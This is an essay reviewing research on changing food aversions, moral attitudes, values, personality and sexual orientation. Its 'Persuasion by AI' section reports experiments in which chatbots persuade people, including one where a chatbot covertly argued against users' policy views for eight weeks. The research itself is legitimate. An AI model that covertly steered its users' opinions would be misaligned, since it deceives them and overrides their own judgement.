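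Change may last less long when people pledge to make it than when they learn a reason for it. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* reports a randomized trial in which French university students pledged to eat less meat for a month. They cut down more during that month than students on a waiting list did, but three months later both groups had cut down by the same amount.

The classroom experiments are also more encouraging than most research on persuading people to eat less meat. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomized studies with about 87,000 participants. The methods ranged from leaflets and text messages to documentaries and lectures. On average, they reduced consumption by only 0.07 standard deviations, and appeals to animal welfare reduced it by 0.03. After a correction for the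 tendency to publish only positive results, the overall average was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the analysis for its open data but objects that Green and colleagues left out small studies, guessed at some effect sizes and handled missing data badly. When they added 22 studies that had fallen short of their standards, the average effect rose to 0.2. But some of the largest effects came from studies that were small or measured only what people ate immediately afterward, and such studies are the most likely to give misleading results.

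Two newer experiments, reported in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025), illustrate the problem. In the first, people in Edinburgh watched a 40-minute video and received a café voucher. Of those who saw a video about the environmental harm of animal farming, 73% chose a meatless meal, compared with 29% of those who saw one about renewable energy. The difference is large, but the experiment included only 39 people and recorded one sandwich choice from each. In the second, with 102 students in Cambridge, about 20% of those who saw a video against animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, and nobody in the control group did.

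A required reading and a discussion can probably change students' opinions about meat and somewhat reduce how much of it they buy. A leaflet usually has much less effect. All three classroom experiments took place in southern California, where many students may already have been partly persuaded.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Unlike students in a philosophy class, people at home don't expect to have their views challenged, and many react badly to a stranger who tells them they are wrong. *Deep canvassing* is a form of door-to-door campaigning that tries to avoid this reaction. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, tells personal stories and listens without judging.

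*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested the method in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The canvasser first told the voter that the law might come to a public vote, asked for the voter's opinion, and played a video with arguments on both sides. Next, the canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and suggested that transgender people might have similar experiences. Finally, the canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind. The conversation took about ten minutes. Voters in the control group had a conversation about recycling instead.

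The 501 people who answered the door then received online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them than the control group. This is more than the average rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months, which is surprising because influential theories hold that people acquire their prejudices in childhood and rarely lose them.

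The conversation also increased support for the law, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale compared with the control group, though this effect appeared only after the survey defined "transgender". Six weeks after the conversations, the researchers showed everyone a television advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, the effect of the advertisement had worn off, but the effect of the conversation persisted.

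Voters' warmth towards the group and their support for a law against discrimination both changed. Warmth is a matter of valence, while support for the law is closer to a moral judgement, but the researchers did not ask whether voters saw the law as a question of right and wrong. They also could not tell which part of the conversation had worked.

In a later experiment, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) sent canvassers to talk to voters about immigrants living in the United States without permission. Some canvassers only made arguments. Others made the same arguments but also exchanged stories with the voter and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The combined approach made voters less hostile to these immigrants and more supportive of policies that help them, and the change lasted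 at least four months.

The change was small, however, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In two further experiments on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 standard deviations for in-person visits and 0.04 for phone calls. The three experiments together included 6,869 voters, so they are a better guide to the effect of deep canvassing than the larger result in Miami.

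Kalla and Broockman think the arguments failed because people want to protect their self-image. To accept an argument, a voter has to admit he was wrong, and he may feel that a stranger has manipulated him. An argument is also easier to dispute than a story about somebody's grandmother. If the canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they still compete for jobs.

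The voters may still have changed their minds for a reason. Someone who hears what it is like to live in fear of deportation learns something relevant to whether deportation is right. The story may have done what an argument does, in a form that people were willing to listen to. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated three ways of using stories, and its evidence favours "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone in the group. This fits the idea that the stories work partly by informing people. If they worked only by making voters feel understood, telling their own story should have been enough.

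Canvassers have also used the method to discuss race and prisons. *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which talking openly about racism helped build support for policies to reduce racial inequality. Earlier research had often found that such talk had no effect or backfired.

### Are moral attitudes harder to change?

Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking, for example, how closely someone's position on an issue is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. People with strong moral convictions are generally harder to persuade and less willing to compromise. This makes sense if they regard their moral views as something like facts. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) compares asking them to compromise with asking them to compromise on the answer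 to 2 + 2.

People may moralize whatever they already feel strongly about, so a correlation between moral conviction and resistance to persuasion cannot show that the conviction causes the resistance. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues tested this in *Making it moral* (2016) by leading some people to see one of their attitudes as based on morality and others to see it as based on something else. A persuasive message then changed the attitude less in the morality group. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the moral label itself seems to have made the attitude more resistant.

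In 2019 Luttrell and another team found that this resistance depends on the kind of argument. Practical arguments about cost and feasibility persuaded only people who did not see the issue in moral terms. Moral arguments could still change the views of people who did. For example, people who thought of recycling as a moral matter became less keen on it after reading that it can be harmful and immoral.

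In three experiments with 4,756 Americans, Kodapanakkal and colleagues used moral or practical arguments to try to turn people against new technologies, such as software that selects job applicants. Some people read that the software could be biased and harmful, and others that it was expensive and inefficient. Both messages reduced support. The moral message also made people see the issue as more of a moral question, while the practical message made them see it as less of one. In the experiment that measured willingness to compromise, the moral message reduced it.

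A moral argument might therefore change someone's mind and then make the new opinion harder to change. The experiments did not test this, since people answered right after reading the message and nobody then tried to reverse the change. Most people have no long-held convictions about hiring software, so these attitudes may have been unusually easy to moralize.

If moral conviction does protect a new opinion, opinions that rest on a moral message should last longer. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* describes an experiment in which 4,488 people watched animated videos about replacing fossil fuels. Some versions explicitly called this a matter of right and wrong. All the versions changed opinions, and much of the change remained three weeks later, but the moral versions did no better at either point. The result gives no support to the idea that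 calling something moral makes persuasion last, though three weeks is a short time and people who hear a moral claim do not necessarily adopt it as a conviction.

In 2023, Brandt and Vallabha found that attitudes central to a person's belief system were no harder to shift than attitudes at its edge. Central attitudes might be expected to resist change because they are connected to many others. For example, changing someone's view of abortion might also mean changing their views on religion, women's rights and the law. The finding counts against the idea that argument cannot reach a person's deepest attitudes. It does not contradict the evidence on moral conviction, because an attitude can have many connections without being moral, and a person can hold an isolated moral view with great conviction.

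There is less evidence about behaviour than about opinions. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, reports mixed evidence on whether they change what people do, and notes that little is known about which conditions matter. The results of the meat studies are also mixed. A class on animal suffering reduced students' meat purchases, but appeals to animal welfare in general hardly reduced consumption.

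### Persuasion by AI

Chatbots make it possible to test arguments on thousands of people while answering each person's objections. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports an experiment in which 1,111 American adults talked with a chatbot about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversations reduced prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, 30–40% of these effects remained.

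The chatbot had no immigrant relatives and no feelings to hurt, so people were presumably not changing their answers out of politeness, as they might with a visitor. A later analysis of the conversations again linked stories to attitude change. Attitudes changed most when the chatbot asked people about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and it told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges of plain information did not predict any change. But people choose how to respond to a chatbot, and those more open to persuasion may have had different conversations from the start.

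In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI affected behaviour as well as survey answers. But people can give money because they heard a good reason or a moving story, or because they were asked persistently, and giving once does not require a change in values.

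*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion by chatbots in an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

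The result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries about AI systems quietly changing what their users want. It is also hard to explain if persuasion works mostly through repeated exposure. Attention is a more likely explanation. In an open debate, people have to think about the policy and answer objections to their view, while someone asking a chatbot for help with something else may barely notice a remark about economics. The hidden arguments may also have been fewer or gentler. Many people may not have seen the economic policy as a matter of right and wrong. The 21-point shift after one conversation could also shrink a good deal within weeks, as the effects of the AI canvassing did.

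## How much do people's values change over adult life?

Persuasion experiments rarely follow people for more than a few months. Panel surveys, like those on unemployment and disability, can track opinions and values for much longer. Their results are easy to misread because people often give different answers even when their views haven't changed.

### When a changed answer is not a changed mind

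Suppose a survey asks a woman whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. She agrees in 2006 and disagrees in 2008. She may have changed her mind, or she may have misread the question, ticked the wrong box, or had a bad week with her own children. She may also never have had a view and made one up each time. Two interviews aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart, but a third helps.

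*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) compares two models of how people answer survey questions over time. Under *active updating*, a person adjusts her last answer in response to what has happened since, and any change carries over into later answers. Under *settled dispositions*, each person has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way, and temporary influences push individual answers above or below it. If someone's second answer differs from her first, her third should be close to the second under active updating, whereas under settled dispositions the first two answers are equally good guides to the third.

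Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer from the other two:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ near 1 means changes last, and a φ near 0.5 means people's answers vary randomly around settled dispositions. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α allows for a shift in the average.

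In this invented example, two people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. For simplicity, α is 0 and β is 1.

| | First answer | Second answer | Predicted third answer if φ = 0.5 | Predicted third answer if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If Anna's third answer is 5 and Ben's is 3, a φ of 0.75 fits both, since 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Researchers estimate one φ for each question from everyone who answered it. A φ of 0.75 could mean that many people changed a little or that a few changed a lot.

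### Opinions over four years

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using interviews with three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each group was interviewed three times over about four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions, and for most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, had a φ of 0.62, higher than three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had really changed their minds, about half should have kept the new answer at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample made a lasting change. Their estimate is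 probably too low, because the half expected to keep the new answer by chance includes some people who really changed their minds. The total would also be 147 if 37 people, still less than 2% of the sample, changed for good and the other 220 split evenly.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested how well each model fits all three answers, whereas their earlier test only predicted the third. They analysed the three groups of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Of the questions that all three groups answered, 69 fitted settled dispositions better in every group. Only three fitted active updating better in every group: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question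 is a useful check on the method, because someone who buys a gun usually still owns it two years later.

All three concern what people do or own. Public behaviour in general changed more durably than private opinion. Half of the data sets on religious activities such as churchgoing showed updating, as did 41% of those on social life. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to keep such changes in place. For example, a woman who starts going to church makes friends there who give her a reason to come back, but nobody expects her to keep a new opinion about taxes.

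Attitudes to gay rights were an exception among opinions. In the 2020 study, answers to all six questions on the subject changed lastingly, at a time when Barack Obama and other leading politicians were announcing their support for same-sex marriage. Some other apparent exceptions involve no change of values. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the group whose interviews began under one president and ended under another, but these people may have judged both presidents by the same standards.

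Age made a difference on a minority of questions. People up to the age of 30 made some lasting changes in whether they trusted others and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but older people showed no sign of this. On a few other questions, older people were more likely to change their views for good. One example is whether ageing parents should live with their children, which the young have perhaps not yet had to think about.

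Vaisey and Kiley stress that a settled attitude may still shift if circumstances change, and that their method can only detect changes that happened during the four years. No one tried to change the participants' minds with a particular method, so an opinion that stayed the same may be resistant to argument, or the person who holds it may not have heard a good argument against it.

### Longer surveys

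Four years is a short part of an adult life. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed surveys that ran for up to 36 years, using a model that allowed each person's answers to drift steadily up or down. This model of lasting change fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, which seems to contradict the American results.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a large enough survey, researchers can detect even a tiny drift, and Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that Lersch's respondents moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. They argue that researchers should ask how much people change, since almost everyone changes a little. Using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, they divided the variation in people's answers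 into three parts:

| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
| Lasting change during the survey | 3–8% |
| Short-term fluctuation and error | 22–37% |

With the fluctuation and error excluded, lasting change accounted for about 9% of the variation on the median question and 26% at most. Most of the lasting differences between adults therefore arose before the survey began, a period that includes part of their adult lives. A man who changed his views at 35 and joined a survey at 40 counts as stable, so the 9% understates how much people change over adulthood as a whole.

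Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. On more than 80% of the questions, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates. Perhaps graduates had already heard many of the arguments on these questions and made up their minds.

### Schwartz's basic values

Most of these survey questions are about particular issues, and a person can change her view of marijuana laws without changing what she cares about. To study broader aims, most psychologists use the theory of basic human values that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It lists ten values that people in all cultures recognise but rank differently. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Someone who cares a lot about power, for example, tends to care less about the welfare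 of strangers. The ten values form four groups, with hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure) on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, tracked these groups of values in two German surveys. One covered 242 highly educated peace activists over 18 years, and the other covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years. The table gives the average change in standard deviations, calculated roughly from the published figures.

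| Group | Values | Activists, age 28 to 46 | General population, age 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (care for those close to you) | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | −0.1 | −0.5 to −0.7 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | 0 | −0.7 |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | +0.4 | +0.6 |

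The changes in the general population are much larger than 0.07 standard deviations per decade. One reason may be that this survey began when people were about 21, an age at which values are still changing. Another is that the survey did not use Schwartz's questionnaire and measured "conservation" by how important people thought it was to have children and a happy partnership. These things naturally matter more to people at 45 than at 21, even if they don't value tradition more. The activists, however, rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and those also became more important to them.

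Both samples consisted of people born between about 1965 and 1978, so the effects of age are hard to separate from the effects of events in Germany as they grew older. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis of 2007–08 may have made people less open to change. Only 22% of participants in the larger survey took part across the full 26 years, so some of the apparent change comes from comparing different people.

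A group's average can also change while its members keep the same ranking. If everyone becomes more traditional by the same amount, for example, the order from most to least traditional stays the same. Researchers measure this *rank-order stability* by correlating people's scores at two times. From one round to the next, the correlations were between about 0.5 and 0.7 for the activists and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the general population. Correlations of this size could reflect considerable changes in ranking, but unreliable answers also lower them. About 45% of the variation in the activists' scores came from individuals answering differently at different times, but steady trends explained only about 3–5%. Most of the change therefore looks like the fluctuation that Kiley and Vaisey found in American opinions.

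Other studies have found similar results. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 samples of adults, reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events. Average changes were small and seldom matched theoretical predictions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed Dutch adults for 12 years and found that people's values changed somewhat in every generation, and most in the youngest.

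### War, children and moving abroad

Major life events might change people's values more than ordinary years do. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies of people's values before and after events such as war, emigration, university or the birth of a child. The average change was 0.33 standard deviations, but the studies differed so much that Pop and David put little weight on this number. The largest changes were in conservation values, which shifted by 0.94 after war or terrorism and by 0.79 after economic upheaval, though these figures come from only three and two samples, respectively.

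Pop and David also included studies that tracked people over time without any particular life event. Values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations in these studies, at least as much as after emigration and about as much as during education. So students who become more tolerant at university might have become more tolerant anyway.

Even the overall figure is probably too high. Pop and David looked for change in any direction, and every effect they report is positive, including those for groups of values that should move in opposite directions. This suggests that they may have counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. If so, random ups and downs would add to the total instead of canceling out. Their tables by type of event also omit results that were not statistically significant.

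### Trying to change values on purpose

A few researchers have tried to change people's values directly. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) ran three experiments with 142 students in the United States and Israel. Some students spent 30 minutes on exercises designed to make them value benevolence more. They read evidence that helping others is good for the helper, checked off kind things they had done, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

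The students who had done the kindness exercises came to rate benevolence as more important, by about half a standard deviation, and were more willing to volunteer. Their willingness to volunteer suggests that the exercises changed more than their ratings, which they might have felt obliged to raise after writing an essay in praise of kindness. In the third experiment, with 58 students, the effect was still there four weeks later.

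*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments of this kind, including these three. Most participants were students, and most effects were small to medium. In one experiment, researchers showed students an invented ranking in which their peers put one group of values first. The students then rated that group as more important and the opposite group as less important, as Schwartz's circle predicts. This change looks more like conformity than reflection.

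In other experiments that did ask people to reflect, students who listed reasons why values such as helpfulness were or were not important then rated those values as more important. Gregory Maio and James Olson, who ran these experiments, think that many values are "truisms", which people accept from childhood and never learn to defend. In a related experiment, students wrote reasons for or against equality and then read an attack on it. Afterwards, they gave equality a higher importance rating than students who had not prepared reasons. Thinking about a value can apparently change how important it seems and protect it from later attacks.

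It is unclear how long these changes last. Only two of the 25 experiments measured values four weeks or more afterwards. One was the benevolence experiment. In the other, 70 female students in Japan imagined how pleasant it would be to realise each of a list of values, and their ratings rose immediately. Three months later, only protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still rated more highly. Russo and colleagues regard lasting change as an unsolved question and suggest that adapting to a new environment may be the most effective way to change values, but their evidence for this suggestion is a simulated space mission with a crew of four.

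### How a society changes when its members hardly do

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Such a large change across a country is hard to explain if adults seldom change their opinions permanently.

Public opinion changes partly through *generational replacement*, as young adults take the place of people who die. Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people turn 18. If 30% of those who die supported legal marijuana and 80% of the new adults do, support rises by one percentage point a year. After 20 years it has risen by 20 points, though nobody has changed their mind. Kiley and Vaisey think American opinion on marijuana changed mostly in this way during the years they studied.

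However, with 2% of adults replaced each year, replacement can raise support by at most two points a year, even if everyone who dies was against and every new adult is in favour. Any faster shift requires people to change their minds, as many Americans did about same-sex marriage. Replacement probably doesn't fully explain the shift on interracial marriage either. A 30-year-old who supported the ban in 1972 was only 60 when the question was dropped, so many of those supporters must still have been alive and had presumably changed their minds or learned to keep quiet.

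The evidence for replacement could also miss changes that everyone shares. If everyone's opinion shifts by the same amount, the shift appears in α, the change in the average, and φ can stay at 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley partly addressed this by testing a model in which neither individuals nor the average changed, and it fitted acceptably in 83% of their data sets. But a slow shared drift would be hard to see in four years and could still add up over a lifetime.

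Generational replacement changes a society's values only if the young keep their views as they age. A single survey in which older people care more about tradition cannot show whether they always did or came to as they aged. If each generation starts out adventurous and grows cautious by 45, as the German surveys suggest, today's young will come to resemble the people they replace, and the society's overall values will stay much the same.

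## What predicts whether effort will change a preference?

Parents seem to lose their disgust at dirty nappies after months of changing them, while students change their opinions about meat after a reading and a 50-minute discussion. The table compares five kinds of preference, using the methods that worked best for each.

| Preference | What moves it | How much | How long it lasts | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
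| Food aversions | Eating the food again | Tasting made students 18.5 points out of 100 more willing to eat a food than looking at it did | The lead shrank to 7.6 points within a day | Probably narrow, since liking for one vegetable did not spread to others |
| Phobias | Facing the feared thing | About 1.8 standard deviations on an approach test | Most gains last a year, but some fear often returns | To other spiders, though often less in new places |
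| Bodily disgust | Months or years of cleaning up | From clear avoidance to almost none | Apparently after the nappies end | To other bodily sights, but not clearly to moral disgust |
| Moral attitudes | A class, or a conversation that includes stories | 14 percentage points more condemned factory-farmed meat after a class; 0.08 standard deviations after a doorstep conversation | Several weeks for meat purchases, four months for the conversation | Partly to behaviour |
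| Broad values | Half an hour of writing exercises | About 0.5 standard deviations | Four weeks in one small experiment | To willingness to volunteer |

Other methods mostly failed on the same preferences. Learning the true cause of an illness seems to do little to reduce a food aversion, and looking at pictures for five minutes hardly reduces disgust. A good explanation must therefore account for why a method works on one preference and fails on another.

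### Evolved preparedness

Seligman argued that evolution has prepared animals to learn some connections between signals and outcomes more easily than others. Psychologists had assumed that animals could learn any such connection about equally well. According to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, Seligman expected prepared connections to form faster, fade more slowly, and resist instruction, so telling people the danger has passed would not help.

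In 2001 Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka developed this idea into the theory of a "fear module", a brain system that reacts automatically to ancient threats such as snakes and is barely influenced by conscious thought. Mineka and Michael Cook had earlier shown laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys panicking at toy snakes, and the viewers became afraid of the snakes too. When they edited the videos so that the monkeys seemed to panic at flowers, the viewers did not become afraid of them.

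People also seem to learn fears of snakes, spiders and angry faces faster than other fears, and to lose them more slowly, according to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*. An online experiment, *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, found something similar with pictures that looked close or far away. People found the closer pictures more threatening from the start. Some then learned that closer pictures were relatively safe, but their ratings had gone back almost to their starting level when researchers later tested whether the fear had returned.

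Preparedness, an evolved readiness to learn some associations more easily than others, explains how preferences form better than how long they last. It fits taste aversions well, since rats that fall ill avoid the flavour but not the light and noise that came with it. But spiders are a standard example of a prepared fear, and a single treatment session of about three hours greatly reduces that fear in most people who have it. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone to dislike a made-up brand, yet in the laboratory such dislikes survived extinction, in which the brand is shown repeatedly without the unpleasant thing it was paired with.

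The experimental support for preparedness is also mixed. A rival explanation is that people fear some animals more than others because those animals seem more unpredictable and uncontrollable. *Understanding animal fears* found that people's ratings of how unpredictable an animal is accounted for 98% of the differences in how much they feared various animals, and ratings of how uncontrollable it is accounted for 94%. But these are correlations, and people who are already afraid of spiders may find them unpredictable because of that fear.

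### What kind of evidence the system accepts

In 2001 the psychologists Edward Royzman and John Sabini argued that disgust, unlike most emotions, is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that a person's beliefs and desires do not affect it. A man who is angry about being shoved usually calms down when he learns that it was an accident, but someone who knows that a piece of fudge is only shaped like dog faeces may still not want to eat it.

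Stanford's philosophy thesis, *How The Cognitive Penetrability Of Emotions Undermines Rational Sentimentalism* (2013), illustrates impenetrability with an example from vision. If you press on your eyeball while looking at a computer screen, the screen seems to move, even though you know it is still. Stanford argues that disgust, by contrast, is penetrable. Small children happily play with faeces and learn from their parents to find them disgusting, often during toilet training. Adults can reduce their disgust by planning in advance to stay calm, or by *reappraisal*, thinking about the thing differently, such as by reminding themselves that a spider will not give them a disease.

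Reappraisal lowers people's disgust ratings. *A randomized trial that compared brain activity, efficacy and plausibility of open-label placebo treatment* showed disgusting pictures to three groups. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who used reappraisal rated their disgust at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.9 for people who just looked, a difference of about one standard deviation. People who knowingly took a placebo averaged 5.3. *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes* reports that reappraisal can also affect moral and political judgements, but that suppressing the feeling does not reduce disgust.

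These results count against the claim that thought never affects disgust. But the people who used reappraisal still found the disgusting pictures much worse than neutral ones, which they rated at 1.2. The ratings also do not show whether their disgust stayed lower after they stopped reappraising. Stanford's point about children is weaker evidence, because a toddler who copies her mother's grimace has not been persuaded of anything, and disgust could be easy to train even if it is hard to change by argument.

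Several of the experiments fit a more modest version of Royzman and Sabini's idea, that each kind of preference responds to only some kinds of evidence. An announcement that the shocks were over changed what people expected but mostly didn't change what they disliked. Tasting pea soup helped more than looking at it. Moral arguments could persuade people who saw an issue in moral terms, but practical arguments failed to.

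The idea fits the parents less well. A dirty nappy is as contaminating after two years as on the first day, so if disgust faded only when something proved to be clean, parents should stay disgusted. Perhaps their disgust fades because they learn that nappies seldom make them ill. But almost any result would fit if we could choose the relevant evidence afterwards, so defenders need to say in advance which evidence will change a preference.

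### Childhood, other people and practice

Preferences learned early may be harder to unlearn, but the evidence is mixed. The panel surveys give the idea some support, since most of the lasting differences between adults already existed when the surveys began. However, Seligman was an adult when he acquired his persistent aversion to béarnaise, and disgust at faeces seems to fade when people become parents, although it is among the first things children learn from their parents.

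Other people's approval can help a change last. Mexican children learn to like chili at meals with relatives who enjoy it, and changes in churchgoing last longer than most changes in private opinion. But social reinforcement does not explain food aversions. Nobody rewarded Seligman for disliking the sauce, and watching another student eat the pea soup did not reliably make it more appealing that day.

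The amount of practice might explain why two years of changing nappies seem to achieve what five minutes of looking at pictures did not, but it does not explain why a single session of exposure works about as well as several, or why extra servings of daikon made little difference to how much children ate six months later. People who had been unemployed before also took a new spell of unemployment just as hard as people who had not. More practice can add little if it repeats something the person has already learned, such as that spiders are harmless in one particular room.

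### Attempts to change sexual orientation

Few of these experiments required anyone to work at a change for years. Many people have spent years trying to change their sexual orientation, often for religious reasons. Their methods have included prayer, avoiding people they find attractive, counselling and electric shocks. The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) describes same-sex attraction as a normal variant of human sexuality and not a disorder. The attempts to change it are relevant here because they combine strong motivation with long effort and social pressure.

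The Association's review covered 55 studies published between 1960 and 2007. The few rigorous ones dated from 1969 to 1978 and mostly tested *aversive* treatments, which pair sexual images or thoughts with something unpleasant. Lasting change was uncommon. Participants remained attracted to their own sex, though some became less physically aroused, in some cases by sexual images of any kind. An earlier review of controlled studies had found that, after treatment, 26% of 179 participants became more aroused by the other sex and 8% had sex with someone of the other sex. These results were more common among men who had already felt some attraction to women.

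Only one study compared treated men with untreated ones. The treated men had sex with women more often than before, but with men just as often. The treatment changed part of their behaviour, but there was no sign that it weakened their original preference.

Some of the treatments did harm. In one experiment with 46 participants, one person lost all sexual feeling and left the study, two became severely depressed, and four became mildly depressed. Another study reported harm to half of its 16 participants. The review concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm, but it could not estimate how common harm is. No recent study was good enough to show whether newer, non-aversive methods worked. Some people who had tried them felt harmed, and others felt they had benefited.

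Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) followed people over time, which most earlier studies had not done. Their paper, *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation*, surveyed about 320 current and former Mormons from sexual minorities in 2022 and again in 2024. The team deliberately included both conservative and liberal researchers and registered its plans in advance. Three-quarters of the participants had tried at some point to change or reduce their same-sex attractions. In 2022, 43 were still trying or had stopped within the past year. Two years later, only 16 of those 43 were still trying.

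On a seven-point scale, same-sex attraction rose by an average of 0.04 points among those who were trying to change it or had just stopped trying, and fell by 0.03 among the others. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the efforts are unlikely to have reduced attraction by more than about 0.2 points on average. Attraction to the other sex did not reliably change either. A few individuals may still have changed, and people who had come to think of themselves as straight before 2022 might not have joined the study. Only 57% of those surveyed in 2022 took part again.

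In 2022, the people who were trying to change were more depressed than the others, scoring 9.7 versus 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 27. Two years later the gap was smaller, at 7.8 versus 5.9, and the groups did not differ in suicidality. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that trying to change may harm people's mental health. But they did not measure depression before the attempts began, so they cannot rule out that people who were already unhappy were more likely to try.

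Researchers have had the same disagreement about suicide. In their commentary *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*, Meyer and Blosnich (2022) describe a national survey in which people who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having thought about suicide. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objected that some of these thoughts might have preceded the change efforts. He reanalysed the data using measures of current distress and behaviour, and reported no lasting behavioural harm. Meyer and Blosnich reply that his methods were flawed. A measure of current harm would also miss people who suffered at the time and later recovered. The survey shows that change efforts and suicidal thoughts are associated, but not how much of the association is causal.

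The results on attraction count against two of the explanations. In Lefevor's study, the people trying to change went to church more often and felt closer to their religious community than the others did. Neither this social support for change nor the effort itself measurably changed whom they found attractive.

### Attempts to change one's personality

People have had more success changing their personalities. Personality traits are not values, but they include lasting tendencies in how people feel, such as how strongly they react to stress. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, most of them of psychotherapy or other clinical treatment. Traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks, and the change persisted at later follow-ups. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* adds that emotional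 stability changed most and that most of the change came in the first weeks of treatment. Most of these patients wanted relief from a mental health problem and were not trying to change their personalities.

Other trials recruited people who did want to change a trait. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a trial that offered 1,523 people three months of coaching through a phone app. In the main results, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) found that people who received the coaching changed in the direction they wanted by about half a standard deviation more than people on a waiting list. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. Friends and relatives also noticed a difference in people who had wanted to increase a trait,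 but not in those who had wanted to decrease one. However, only 552 of the 1,523 completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, and people who felt it was working may have been more likely to stay.

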